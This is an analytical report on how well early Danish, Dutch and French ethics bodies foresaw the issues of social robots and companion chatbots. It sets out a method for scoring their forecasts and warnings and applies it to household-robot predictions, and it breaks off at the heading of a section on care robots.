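# How well early national ethics bodies anticipated the problems of social AI

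## The reports, their authors and the machines they had in view

Social robots are physical machines that interact with people in everyday settings through speech, gesture, touch or displayed emotion. Between about 2005 and 2015, several official advisory bodies in Europe published reports on the ethical questions they raise: whether a robot may act as if it had feelings, how care changes when a machine takes over part of it, and who is responsible for the damage when a robot has learned something wrong. The fullest reports came from Denmark, the Netherlands and France. Few households at the time owned a robot more advanced than a toy. Machine companionship reached a mass public after 2022, mostly through chatbots, which converse in text or speech and have no body. The term "social AI" covers any AI system, with or without a body, that people relate to as if it were someone.

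Governments still turn to national ethics bodies for early warning, so the quality of the first warnings matters. Judging them fairly requires knowing what kind of body wrote each report, for whom, and which machines its authors had seen at work.

### Three kinds of adviser

A national ethics council is an official body that gives opinions to government, parliament and the public on ethical questions, usually in medicine and biology. In April 1984, during an intense media debate about reproductive technology, Denmark's Minister for the Interior set up a committee, which in October proposed a central ethical council for the health service. Parliament passed the act creating the council in June 1987, and Det Etiske Råd began work on 1 January 1988. The Danish Council on Ethics' *About us* describes it as an independent institution that generates debate and has no legislative, executive or judicial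 functions. It advises parliament, ministers and public authorities, and its 17 members are a mix of professionals and laypeople.

Nobody can instruct the Council, but it has close ties to parliament. According to the Danish Parliament's *The Committee on the Danish Council of Ethics*, a parliamentary committee of nine nominates nine of the 17 members, four ministers nominate the other eight, and the Council tells the committee about its statements before publishing them. The committee may propose topics, and the Council decides whether to take them up. The Council's job also includes informing the public, which an older description of the Council in the German Bundestag's web archive lists directly after recommendations to the Minister of Health.

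Parliamentary technology assessment offices study the social effects of new technology to inform a parliament. They tend to end with policy options, whereas an ethics council would end with a moral position. For example, the European Parliament's office, STOA (2018), studied assistive technologies for people with disabilities and offered members a list of possible actions, including a human right to accessibility, privacy by design and a guarantee that human care stays available. The Rathenau Instituut in The Hague does this work for the Dutch parliament.

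A research-ethics commission addresses scientists. It is easily confused with the local committees that approve or reject individual experiments on people, which Denmark also has. CERNA, the French advisory commission for the ethics of research in information and communication technology, gives scientists in that field general guidance and does not approve individual projects.

These differences affect what it is reasonable to expect of each report. An ethics council that addresses parliament can be faulted for failing to ask for a law, unlike a commission that addresses only engineers.

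### The Danish, Dutch and French texts

The Danish Council, whose remit covers biotechnology and the health service, came to robots through a wider debate about intelligent technologies that bring human biology and machines close together. It opened this debate to the public in autumn 2007, with a website, media coverage and a long series of events around the country. Two statements followed, one on cyborg technology (the joining of information technology to the brain and central nervous system) and one on social robots. A working group of four members under Klavs Birkholm prepared the second, Thomas Laursen of the secretariat drafted it, and the full Council adopted it on 17 November 2009. Det Etiske Råd's *Sociale robotter* (2010), a booklet of some 25 pages, went to four parliamentary committees: social affairs, health, science and technology, and the committee that follows the Council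 itself. The foreword mentions no outside commission.

The Danish Council identified four current or future uses for social robots: care, help in the home, entertainment and war. It gave nearly all its attention to the first two, and none of its recommendations concerns the military. The recommendations cover care and therapy, product liability, robots that simulate an inner life, and surveillance and privacy. The Council meant them as guidelines for politicians and developers to keep in mind, and said that further problems would arise that were hard to foresee. Its general attitude to social robots was friendly. The national dementia centre, Videnscenter for Demens, announced the statement under the headline *Etisk Råd blåstempler robotter i demenspleje* (2010), which roughly means that the Council had given robots in dementia care its stamp of approval, but added that the text was meant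 to feed further discussion.

The most useful part of the booklet for today's readers is its definition of relationship technology as technology that works because people enter into an emotional or social relation with it. The relation is the user interface. A robot seal, for example, calms a person only if that person really gives it care and lets it affect them. Members added that the ethical questions arise however artificial intelligence develops, because people were already forming relations with the robots of 2009, which certainly had no feelings, consciousness or free will. The definition does not require the technology to have a body, and the Council wrote about robots because they were the relationship technology it knew of.

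The Dutch report *Overal robots* ("Robots everywhere"; Royakkers, Daemen and van Est, 2012) concluded a Rathenau project that Martijntje Smits had led from January 2008 to September 2011. It covers the spread of robots beyond the factory into five fields: the home, care, road traffic, the police and the army. For each field, it examines what the technology could do and promised to do, which social and moral questions experts foresaw, and which of those questions politicians ought to put on the agenda. Interviews with roboticists, a police innovation manager and a member of parliament who had served as an army officer appear between the chapters. The last chapter contains recommendations for politics and policy.

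The book covers so much that robots as company get only part of one chapter, under the heading of amusement, and come up again in the chapter on care. Its working definition of a robot is an intelligent, usually networked machine that performs physical actions with some autonomy in a complex environment. It rejects the robot industry's provisional definition, which made usefulness to people part of what a service robot is, because the book was supposed to find out whether such robots are useful. Its own definition suits self-driving cars and drones but excludes programs that only talk.

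France came last, in November 2014, when CERNA, which dates from 2012, published its report on the ethics of robotics research. Grinbaum, Chatila and four colleagues (2017) later set out its main chapters in English in *CERNA Mission and Context*. They state that the recommendations concern only researchers and engineers who are preparing, designing or carrying out a project. The commission divided its material into three areas: autonomy and decision-making; the imitation of living beings, including emotional and social interaction, where companion robots belong; and therapy together with the enhancement of the human body.

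CERNA also declined, on principle, to set new ethical standards. Its members argued that rules based on the moral judgment of the moment may soon be obsolete in such a fast-moving field, just as early observers of the car could hardly have imagined the traffic jam, or even had the concept. They asked for procedures instead. Research institutions should have working ethics committees for information technology, and a team that aims at near-perfect resemblance between a robot and a living being must consult one. The French text contains few predictions and consists mostly of instructions to study the effects, attachment and what happens to small children. It is therefore hard to prove CERNA wrong, and where it was right, it had usually just named the right topic.

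Several other texts are shorter or narrower. The Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Publications of the Bioethics Commission* lists an opinion on the ethics of developing and using assistive technologies, dated 13 July 2009. Norway's health ministry commissioned a 2010 report on welfare technology, the Nordic name for equipment that helps older and disabled people manage by themselves. A summary is available as the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Ethical challenges with welfare technology*. It notes that some of this equipment has new functions, such as supporting social relationships, that there was little evidence about outcomes, and that each kind would need its own assessment. Sweden's medical ethics council, Smer, took up robots in the care of older people in 2014. The British *Principles of Robotics* came out of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a research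 funder.

Only the Danish, Austrian and Swedish bodies are ethics councils in the strict sense. The Rathenau Instituut assesses technology, CERNA advises researchers, the Norwegian text is a health report to a ministry, and the British principles come from a funder. The common phrase "what the ethics councils said about robots" therefore covers a fairly mixed group of sources.

### Paro, Aibo and Kismet

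The Danish booklet bases most of its argument on three machines. One is Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal, which a few Danish care homes introduced from 2007. It has many touch sensors and responds to handling and speech with small squeaks that sound pleased or displeased. The Council thought of it as an interactive pet. Staff had found that it calmed some people with dementia and lifted their mood while they were using it, but Danish trials had found no evidence of a healing effect, and residents rarely stayed interested without help from staff. The Council saw one clear advantage over a live animal, which was that people could stroke Paro and talk to it for as long as they needed.

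Royakkers and colleagues report that the designers of the robot seal began with a cat, which test subjects disliked, probably because people know how a cat behaves and the robot behaved differently. The seal passed as real because most people have never had a real seal pup on their lap to compare it with.

Aibo was Sony's robot dog. According to the Dutch report, it went on sale in 1999 for more than 2,000 euros, sold about 150,000 units and went out of production in 2006 because it made no profit. The dog could act out six emotions, including joy, anger and fear. Its built-in drives included curiosity and hunger (it went looking for its charger), and its owner could shape its behaviour by reward. The last version obeyed more than a hundred commands but did not converse. The Danish Council was interested in a research finding that owners treated the dog as both a gadget and a creature with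 an inner life, while knowing perfectly well that it was a machine.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Kismet, an odd-looking robot head with large lips and eyes and cat-like ears, to study how people, especially children, respond to a robot. It was never sold. Kismet could direct its gaze at things, and internal scales governed when it looked bored or excited. The Danish Council emphasised that it understood no language. It reacted to tone of voice, whatever the language, much as a baby or a pet recognises praise or prohibition from the sound alone. Members concluded that people will form a relation with a machine long before anyone builds a complete artificial mind. *Social Robots and Society* defines anthropomorphism, the psychological term for this readiness, as the human tendency to attribute human qualities to parts of nature and to technologies as well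 as to other people.

The machines that did use words had limited language. The Furby, a furry toy that sold more than 40 million units, had a vocabulary of about 200 short words in a language of its own. PaPeRo, a knee-high robot from the Japanese company NEC, could recognise speech, form simple sentences and fetch the weather forecast or a horoscope from the internet, but each cost about 40,000 euros to make and NEC did not sell it. Repliee Q2, a Japanese android with silicone skin that seemed to breathe, could only play recorded speech. Royakkers and colleagues judged that even the most advanced social robots communicated at a very primitive level, and that buyers soon lost interest because they could predict the responses. Five years later, Grinbaum and colleagues reported that most robots in private hands were still cleaning devices and toys, that humanoid robots interacted in a rudimentary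 way, and that only a handful of experiments had looked at the long-term use of companion robots.

The reports therefore drew on experience with machines that interacted through touch, gaze, posture and tone, mostly with old people in care homes and children at play. The novelty of these machines wore off.

The Dutch book also discusses chatbots. Royakkers and colleagues mention Anna, the virtual assistant on IKEA's website, and give more room to Cleverbot, which built its replies from what people had earlier written in answer to similar questions. Some claimed that Cleverbot had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a written conversation, at a technology festival in India in 2011. Royakkers and colleagues recommend a video of two Cleverbots talking to each other, which they found lifelike, very strange and on the whole funny. They then remark that social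 interaction between people depends above all on non-verbal signals, and turn to machines that read faces. This single paragraph on chatbots, in a book about five kinds of robot, is about as close as any of the three main texts comes to the form AI companionship later took.

A newspaper columnist applied the Danish report to a companion that was only a voice before the experts did. In January 2014, four years after the report was published, Eleanor Robertson began The Guardian's *What are the ethics of human-robot relationships?* with a scene from Spike Jonze's film *Her*, in which a bodiless operating system tells her lonely owner that she has read his entire email archive and asks when he will be ready to date again. In a passage that Currier (2014) reposted on an ethics blog, Robertson wished she could have given Jonze the report before he wrote the script.

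### What arrived after 2022

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that can hold an open-ended conversation. Rival products followed within months. People could talk to them about anything, at any hour, on a phone they already owned, and many began to use them as a friend, partner or confidant. A program used this way is a companion chatbot, whether or not its maker sells it as one. Some companies did sell companions, with a name, face and personality that the user could choose, and a few had done so on a small scale before 2022. The new chatbots were almost the opposite of Kismet, which picked up the tone of speech but none of the words. They could converse in words, but in their plain text form they had no voice, face or body. Language models also largely removed the predictable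 replies and limited conversation that had led buyers to put Furby and Aibo away.

### Which texts to count, and in which language

Limiting this report to ethics councils would exclude the Dutch and French texts, and with them most of the comparison. The report therefore covers any body with an official national role in advising on technology, and notes each time whom that body was addressing. It excludes expert collaborations without a national mandate, such as the European network of roboticists that drafted a *Roboethics Roadmap* and the EU-funded projects ETHICBOTS and RoboLaw, which Grinbaum and colleagues mention. These groups may well have anticipated more than the councils did, but this report assesses only the official advisers.

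The Danish Council of Ethics published an English version of its statement, which Shigeru Yamauchi translated into Japanese as *Recommendations Concerning Social Robots* (2016). The translation carries an update date of 21 October 2010, and the translator's note gives 2007 as the year of first publication. But the public debate began in 2007, and the Council adopted the text in 2009, so a reader who relied on the note would credit the Council with two extra years of foresight.

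The Japanese translation also changes the meaning of some passages. On robots for children and young people, the Council in the Danish original advises lawmakers and society to watch developments and *possibly* regulate the market, where an obvious need for protection *may* turn out to exist. In the Japanese, it says that the market should be regulated and that protection is actually necessary. On Paro, the Danish members reasoned that a robot that holds people's attention only when staff join in is perhaps not a technology employers can use to save on staff, whereas in the Japanese they worry that it will be used as an excuse to do so. The Japanese version also dates Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to 1922 instead of 1942. The changes may have arisen between Danish and English or between English and Japanese, but either way the Council is best judged on its Danish text.

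The French case also requires care with dates. The English article came out in January 2017 and mentions an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems that the IEEE, an international association of engineers, launched in 2016. When the article says "today" or "currently", it may be describing the world two years after the report. Any verdict that depends on what CERNA knew in 2014 must therefore rest on the French text.

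The most serious distortion comes from how such a collection is assembled. A search for reports on social robots finds the bodies that wrote them and misses those that never raised the subject, which anticipated least. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty councils were active in the period, that four wrote about robots, and that three of those four foresaw the main problem. The success rate would be three in four among the councils that wrote reports, but only three in twenty among all active councils.

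The Austrian council's list of its publications is complete, and sixteen entries date from 2005 to 2015. They deal with biobanks, stem cells, vaccination, genetic tests and the end of life, and one, from 2009, concerns assistive technologies. None has the word "robot" in its title. The first that does, on robots in the care of older people, dates from February 2018. Titles are weak evidence, since the 2009 opinion could also discuss robots. Still, Austria's council is the closest example in the record of one that did not raise the subject as such. Germany's council is a similar case, since its opinion on robots in nursing, *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), came a decade after the Danish one.

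A council set up to deal with embryos and organ donors had some excuse for saying nothing about toys and household gadgets, and Denmark's council got to them only because its members happened to be interested in cyborgs. But a government that relied on a silent council to raise such problems still got no warning. The Danish, Dutch and French authors had already chosen to examine the subject, so the quality of their particular claims doesn't show how well national ethics bodies as a whole anticipated the problems.

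## How to turn an ethics report into claims that can be checked

The early ethics bodies did not expect anyone to score their reports. The reports mix forecasts, worries, advice and questions in one paragraph, often in the same cautious tone, so a scorer has to separate them before comparing any of them with what happened.

### Sorting the statements

The scorer first copies out, word for word, every statement about what a technology will do, or may do to people, including the dull ones. The scorer then sorts these claims by type and writes down what would count as success for each, before looking at what happened and giving a verdict. This order matters because someone who starts from the events will tend to write rules that fit them.

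A dated forecast is a statement that something will happen by a named year. A conditional warning is a statement that a certain harm may follow if people use a technology in a certain way. A recommendation is advice, so it is neither true nor false, but it usually rests on a factual belief. The Danish Council wanted rules restricting the physical abilities of home robots because a robot that learns by example might grip a person's arm instead of the object that is usually there. That belief about injuries is a conditional warning and gets a verdict. Whether anyone followed the advice is a separate factual question.

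An open question contains no claim, so its verdict is always "cannot be judged", with a note on whether the topic turned out to matter. One example is CERNA's instruction to consider whether dependence on a machine may harm a person's contact with other people.

Some forecasts have no date. In 2009, the Danish Council thought that a "butler robot" for the home was probably not so far off. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, defined such phrases in advance. "Soon" means one to five years, "not too distant future" means six to ten, and anything "probable" counts as a forecast that it will happen. By these rules, the Council forecast home butler robots between 2015 and 2019. The definitions are arbitrary, but they are the same for every author.

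The same lexicon shows why ethics reports need their own method. Mullins dropped statements with "may", "could" or "perhaps" as non-forecasts, and dropped causal statements ("because of X, Y will happen") as unverifiable. These rules would exclude almost all of the Danish booklet's ethical content, since nearly every worry in it contains a "can" or a "perhaps". Conditional warnings therefore need a looser rule than forecasts, and the scorer has to write one for each warning.

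Each claim then gets one of four verdicts. It is borne out if what it describes happened in time and, for a warning, for the reason the authors gave. It is partly borne out if a substantial part of what it describes happened, or if it happened to only some of the people the authors had in mind. It is not borne out if what it describes did not happen, even though the date passed or people used the technology as described. It cannot be judged if the wording is too vague, the condition never arose or nobody collected the evidence.

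Scorers may be tempted to use a middle verdict to avoid a decision, but they won't necessarily use it for most claims. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) let ten senior US Army scientists give old forecasts partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, but 71 of the 81 forecasts ended up at 0 or 1.

### A dated forecast: a robot in every Korean home

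Royakkers and colleagues write in *Overal robots* that South Korea's information ministry expects every family in the country to own a robot in 2020. Checking even this seemingly simple forecast requires four decisions.

In 2006, the South Korean ministry described household robots as a target. In April, the government planned to put a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020, according to The New York Times' *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home* (2006). In July, the ministry wanted one in every home by 2020, according to UPI's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006). According to a magazine passage that Econlib (2006) quoted in December, the ministry hoped to do it by 2013. Six years later, the Dutch book presented the target as an expectation. A government can miss a target for lack of money or will without having misjudged the technology, and a fair verdict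 should mention this. But the scorer can still mark the sentence as a forecast for 2020, because that is how the book presented it to Dutch readers.

The next step is to define "robot". UPI described a trial in 1,000 households and 40 kindergartens with five types of robot, all on wheels and costing between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars. They were to clean, care for pets, read to children and identify visitors, and users would control half of them by mobile phone. A robot vacuum cleaner does one of these jobs, so it counts on a generous reading, but a smart speaker doesn't count because it doesn't move. The passage on Econlib already contained a warning that it might become hard to say exactly what a robot is.

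Since no product reaches every home, nine in ten is a reasonable threshold for "every household", and half is reasonable for partial success.

Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the named year. The ministry set its 2020 date in 2006, so the forecast's length is 14 years. That allows about four extra years, until 2024. Counting from the Dutch book of 2012 would allow only until 2022, which is less fair because the ministry had already set its date. The forecast says "by 2020", so an early event also counts.

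Under this rule, the forecast came true if at least nine in ten South Korean households owned a mobile household robot of any kind by the end of 2024, partly came true if at least half did, and did not come true if fewer did. The only missing information is how many households owned one.

### A conditional warning: one-sided relations

The Danish Council's warning about self-centredness is harder to turn into a checkable claim, because the Council gave two versions and then partly withdrew the warning. The first version, which the Council attributes to several researchers, is about children. A child who practises on a robot learns a kind of relation in which the other party arouses feelings but has no moral claim to care. The child may carry this habit over to people and become more narcissistic or egoistic. The second version is about users in general. A robot imitates a relation with a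 person or a pet very realistically, but only one side benefits, and this could set a precedent for seeking an emotional return from others without feeling responsible for their welfare. Members compared this with the worries about violent computer games, avatars and artificial identities on social networks, and said they had no clear answer.

That admission brings the passage close to an open question, but it can still be treated as a conditional warning that if many people have emotional relations with machines that display feelings and make no moral demands, they may come to treat other people more selfishly. The Council described a cause, an effect and how one could lead to the other, and it used the worry to justify advice to lawmakers about robots sold to children and young people.

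The condition is that relationship technology is used on a large scale. Companion chatbots count, since they are relationship technology as much as robot seals are. If no such technology had become common, the verdict would be "cannot be judged", whereas a forecast that it would become common by a given date would have failed.

The effect concerns how users treat other people. A scorer could look for measures of helpfulness, patience in a quarrel, or how considerate friends and teachers find the user. Loneliness and spending less time with friends may be serious harms, but they don't count here because they belong to another of the Council's warnings, that machines will replace human contact.

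The evidence also has to show that the machine causes the behaviour. Self-centred people may prefer company that makes no demands on them, so a survey that finds more selfishness among users is weak evidence that the machine made them selfish. Better evidence comes from studies that follow the same people over time or randomly assign who uses the machine.

The warning is therefore borne out if several such studies find that users become less considerate, and partly borne out if the effect fades quickly or appears only in one group, such as young children. It is not borne out if good studies looked for the effect and found none. If nobody has measured it, the verdict is "cannot be judged". The Council offered the worry as a reason for lawmakers to pay attention, so it is fair to ask whether the effect is large enough to deserve that, even though negative studies cannot strictly disprove a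 claim that something "may" happen.

### Where scoring goes wrong

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee than it was. Readers now are likely to think of ChatGPT when they read the Danish pages on relationship technology. The bias shows when a summary of a text about a mechanical seal uses words such as "app" or "chatbot", or when a report lists only a few successful predictions. Most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, with believers citing a few old predictions that look prescient and sceptics citing a few that failed badly. One of the sources that Kott and Perconti scored was a 1991 adventure novel by an army intelligence officer, and they found some of the weapons in it uncannily accurate. They advised scoring several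 forecasters together so that one such author doesn't distort the results. For the Danish booklet, the precaution is to list the butler robot that fetches a carton from the fridge along with the passages on feelings.

A scorer can test whether a claim is checkable by trying to describe a future in which it is false. This is impossible for the Danish Council's remark about further, unforeseen problems. Open Philanthropy gives an example of vague wording, a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A forecast also cannot fail if what it predicts already exists. Mullins found one from 1964 that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy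 in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts from government documents took more interpretation than others, so official texts need particular care.

A report's quoted forecasts are easy to mistake for its own. The opening chapter of *Overal robots* contains, besides the Korean sentence, a Japanese ministry's forecast of a home robot market worth about 48 billion euros in 2025, a European industry platform's claim that robots would rapidly become a consumer market from 2020, and Bill Gates's view that every household would have a "smart mobile device" by 2025. Royakkers and colleagues attribute each of these and cite them to show, correctly, that governments and companies shared a vision. Their own claim in these pages is that the robot revolution will beyond dispute have a great influence on society, and they give no date or measure. Mullins dropped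 the Brundtland report, the United Nations' 1987 report on sustainable development, from the study because it cited other people's forecasts. An advisory body that repeats industry forecasts without comment still gives them some authority, so the scorer can record the repetition as a lapse of judgement while leaving the forecasts out of the body's count.

The last error is to credit a warning when the predicted harm happened for a different reason. The Danish Council saw an obvious risk that care homes short of money would use Paro and washing machines for people to cut back on human care. If human care fell during a staff shortage in homes that had never bought a robot, the warning would still have failed, because robots did not cause the decline. Checking for the same trend where the technology is absent can reveal this error. The device may, however, differ from the one the Council had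 in mind. If managers cut visits because residents had a chatbot to talk to, the Council would deserve credit, since technology would have replaced human care as it warned.

### How often long-range forecasts succeed

Even careful forecasters are often wrong, so a scorer needs to know what success rate to expect. Four studies give a rough idea. Fye and colleagues examined technology forecasts that looked different lengths of time ahead, and Mullins later applied a similar method to forecasts at least ten years ahead. Kott and Perconti scored forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reviewed 100 forecasts for the year 2000 that the futurologists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. According to Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, Albright had a panel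 of eight experts judge them.

| Study | Forecasts | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, various distances | Event within 30% of the forecast's length either side of the named year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten years or more ahead | The same | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Albright | 100 forecasts from 1967 for 2000 | Panel found them good and timely | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computers and communication |
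| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts from the 1990s for 2020 | The technology exists somewhere, if only in tests or trials | 76% overall, 87% for information technology, 65% for physical technology |

Much of the gap between 35% and 76% probably comes from how the studies defined success. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if anyone in a technologically developed country had a working, tested system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. By that standard, the Korean forecast would count as correct if a single company sold a home robot. Ethics bodies write about effects on society, which depend on how many people use a technology, so the stricter studies are a better guide to their forecasts. Those studies suggest that about one dated forecast in three succeeds.

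Mullins also found that forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, while those based on expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time. Mullins calculated a 21% success rate for random guessing, but the difference between this and the rate for expert opinion was not statistically significant. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, found the random-guess baseline unconvincing and advised against drawing major conclusions from the results. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply for forecasts more than ten years ahead, but in Mullins's sample it stayed between 33% and 36% however far ahead the forecasters looked.

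The figures don't cover conditional warnings. Mullins left them out, and Kott and Perconti turned "it is possible, if research succeeds" into a plain assertion that the technology would exist. So there is no usual success rate to compare the Danish warnings with. The three main European texts also contain few dated forecasts of their own, so a high success rate could be luck. If ten forecasts each have a 35% chance of success, six or more will succeed about one time in ten.

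"Cannot be judged" should also be a common verdict. Mullins filtered out vague statements first and could still establish the outcome for only 57% of the rest. A success rate also leaves out what forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti considered this the most serious limitation of their study, because failing to foresee a technology can do as much damage as forecasting one that never comes.

### The case against scoring

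This approach assumes that ethics bodies should be judged on foresight, and several writers on technology would disagree. The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. A new technology is easy to steer because few people have invested in it or depend on it, but nobody yet knows its effects. Once the effects are plain, companies and users have come to rely on it, and change is slow and expensive. In 2009 Denmark could easily have regulated social robots, but the evidence came from a few care homes with robot seals. By the time evidence about companion chatbots began to accumulate, they were already widely used. A body that writes early will inevitably get a good deal wrong, and marking it down for this penalises it for giving advice when that advice could still have made a difference.

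One answer to the dilemma is CERNA's choice to recommend procedures instead of new ethical standards, which might soon be obsolete. CERNA says a research team should specify at the design stage who a robot is for, where people can use it and whether it will greatly affect their lives. The team should also build in tools for tracing what the robot did. CERNA is better judged by whether French laboratories adopted these practices than by a count of its predictions. But it did make some predictions. Grinbaum and colleagues call it very likely that military robots will share decisions with their operators or take them over entirely, and say robots "may soon" work alongside people. Under Mullins's lexicon, "soon" means one to five years, but the sentence would be discarded because it says "may".

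David Guston, an American political scientist, separates anticipation from prediction. His *Understanding ‘anticipatory governance’* (2013) defines anticipatory governance as a broad capacity in society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Like a fire drill, anticipation in this sense prepares people for an event without telling them when it will happen. The question for the Danish Council would then be whether its work left parliament and regulators readier for companion machines of any kind. That question also has a factual answer, because the Council wanted someone to follow robot technology continuously and comment on it from an ethical point of view, and we can check whether this happened.

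Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher in Darmstadt, has a different complaint, which he first made about the ethics of nanotechnology. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the Soft Machines blog, describes his objection to a slide from "if" to "then". A writer supposes that molecular machines are possible, infers that the world must prepare for an age of abundance, and treats the preparation as a task for today, although nobody has tested whether the supposition is likely. The future then seems inevitable, and ethical attention goes to incredible prospects instead of the current developments that need it.

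A conditional warning has this form, so the objection applies to much of the Danish booklet. The Council's warnings about feelings are easy to defend, because people already had relations with Paro and Aibo. Its warnings about robots that make their own decisions are harder to defend. There it argued that possibilities that sound like pure fiction are relevant to ethics as long as specialists think they can be achieved at some point, which relies on the specialists' confidence instead of a test of likelihood. Defenders of anticipation reply that pictures of the future need not be likely. Urueña (2022) describes frameworks in which many different people use such pictures to reflect on what they are doing now. This reply works better for a workshop than for advice to a parliament, which has to choose what to spend its time on.

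The Dutch philosopher Philip Brey (2012) concedes that nobody can reliably know the social effects of a technology still in research and development. At the earliest stage, when people may not know what devices will result, he accepts that reflection on consequences may be wholly speculative. He replies to Collingridge that ethicists should begin the analysis early anyway and fit each claim to what people can know at that stage. His approach, anticipatory ethics, looks separately at the technology itself, the devices engineers build with it and the uses people find for them. Questions about the technology itself need the least forecasting, because they follow from how it works, while questions about uses need the most, so ethicists draw on forecasting studies to answer them.

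In the Danish case, any machine that works through emotional relations will raise the issue of pretended feelings, whatever it looks like, while questions about robot seals in dementia wards concern one particular use. If Brey is right, the Council's claims about relationship technology in general should have held up better than its claims about care homes when the technology changed from seals to chatbots.

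Verdicts on a report's warnings can test how well a council understood people's reactions to machines, but not whether its values were sound or its advice wise. Each warning has a condition, an effect and a route between them, and each of these parts can be given a verdict. The full list of warnings also shows where the council's attention went. If many are marked "cannot be judged" because their conditions never arose, that would support Nordmann's complaint.

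Before marking a warning "not borne out", the scorer has to find out whether anyone changed a law, a product or a routine because of it. If a parliament acted on the warning and prevented the harm, that verdict would record a successful warning as a failure.

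## The forecast that companions would be robots in homes and care institutions

The Danish and Dutch advisers pictured a machine companion as an object in the same room as its user. Det Etiske Råd, which thought its "butler robot" was not far off, noted that people in Japan could already buy robots that helped with childminding or handed things to owners who had difficulty moving. Later in the booklet, it expected butler robots "in the somewhat longer term", both in homes and in institutions where people need physical help. It also said that robots as relationship technology were already a reality and would increasingly become everyday technology, however far artificial intelligence got.

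The Council described a social robot that would react when users looked at it or spoke to it, with no keyboard for typing instructions. Its sensors would read their mood from words, posture and body temperature, so that it could tell when to leave them alone. This is a design idea more than a forecast, but it excludes typing, which is how many people later got to know a machine companion.

The Dutch book repeats the bolder forecasts already mentioned: a robot in every Korean household by 2020, a Japanese market of 6,000 billion yen (about 48 billion euros) in 2025, and a European turn to consumers from 2020, which the European Commissioner Neelie Kroes also expected. Royakkers and colleagues call the Japanese market a *thuismarkt*, which normally means a country's domestic market, so the sum probably covers all robots sold in Japan and not only robots for the home. *Beyond the Surface* (Lau,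 van 't Hof and van Est, 2009), an earlier Rathenau study of care robots in Japan, also reported a forecast that robots with advanced manual skills would make up almost half of Japan's shrinking workforce in 2025.

Rathenau's own researchers were much more cautious. Royakkers and colleagues thought it very unlikely that every home would have a robot by 2015, and did not expect this in the medium term either. They expected the social robots on sale to remain fads and gadgets for about ten more years, and did not expect robots to enter care on a large scale in that time. They recalled earlier forecasts. In 1964 the British engineer Meredith Thring predicted that a robot would do most housework by about 1984, and in 1999 a United Nations commission said that robots would conquer the household within ten to fifteen years.

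### Household robots, with and without vacuum cleaners

The later figures in this section are rounded, and most end in 2025. They still need to be checked against the original publications and the 2026 statistics, so the verdicts that depend on them are provisional.

The Korean forecast was far off if "robot" means a companion. One of the better-known Korean companion robots is Hyodol, a talking doll that local governments give to older people who live alone. A little over 10,000 of the country's more than 20 million households have received one, or roughly one in two thousand. Counting other makes would raise the share, but not to anywhere near half.

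The forecast looks better if robot vacuum cleaners count as household robots, as they do under the generous rule set out earlier. They are popular in South Korea, but ownership appears to have stayed well below half of households at the end of 2024, the last date the rule allows. The forecast therefore missed on either definition, though by much less when vacuum cleaners count.

Whether the European forecast came true depends on which robots are counted. The market research firm IDC estimated that companies shipped about 20 million robot vacuum cleaners worldwide in 2024, while factories install roughly half a million industrial robots a year. Counted in units, robots are therefore mainly a consumer product. That was already true when the Dutch book appeared. Royakkers and colleagues report that iRobot had sold more than six million Roomba vacuum cleaners, and Lau and colleagues give a world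 total of only 950,000 industrial robots a few years earlier. The forecast that a consumer market would begin in 2020 deserves little credit, because that market already existed. Robots bought for company are still a niche product.

The Japanese figure is harder to check because nobody knows exactly what the ministry meant to include. Japanese manufacturers' robot orders, mostly for industrial machines and largely for export, came to around one trillion yen a year at their recent peak, about a sixth of the forecast 6 trillion. The service robot business would have to be several times the size of the industrial one to close the gap, and nothing suggests that it is. Robots also make up far less than half of Japan's workforce.

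The Council's forecast of a robot butler has not come true either. The Council described it as "not so far off", which meant 2015 to 2019 by the definitions introduced earlier. Since 2025, a few companies have taken orders for humanoid household helpers at about the price of a car, but this is too late for the forecast and, so far, on too small a scale.

The sceptics were also wrong about robot vacuum cleaners. Royakkers and colleagues considered it unlikely that households would use simple cleaning robots in large numbers, and in 2012 they had good evidence for this. Ordinary vacuum cleaners outsold the robots by between 40 and 400 to one. In a study of early buyers, nearly all had changed their homes to suit the machine, for instance by hiding cables or removing deep carpets, and most still used an ordinary vacuum cleaner. The first washing machines had also sold poorly because they did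 only part of the job. But later robots navigated better, could mop and empty themselves, and were cheaper, and buyers evidently accepted a machine that did only part of the work.

Royakkers and colleagues had also concluded from the history of technology that households tend to buy entertainment before labour-saving machines. In the 1930s, many families bought a radio and then had no money left for a washing machine. They use this as an argument against the vacuum robot, but it would have worked better as an argument about companions, since it suggests that people will readily adopt a machine that amuses them, particularly if it runs on a device they already own.

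### Care robots and the shortage of staff

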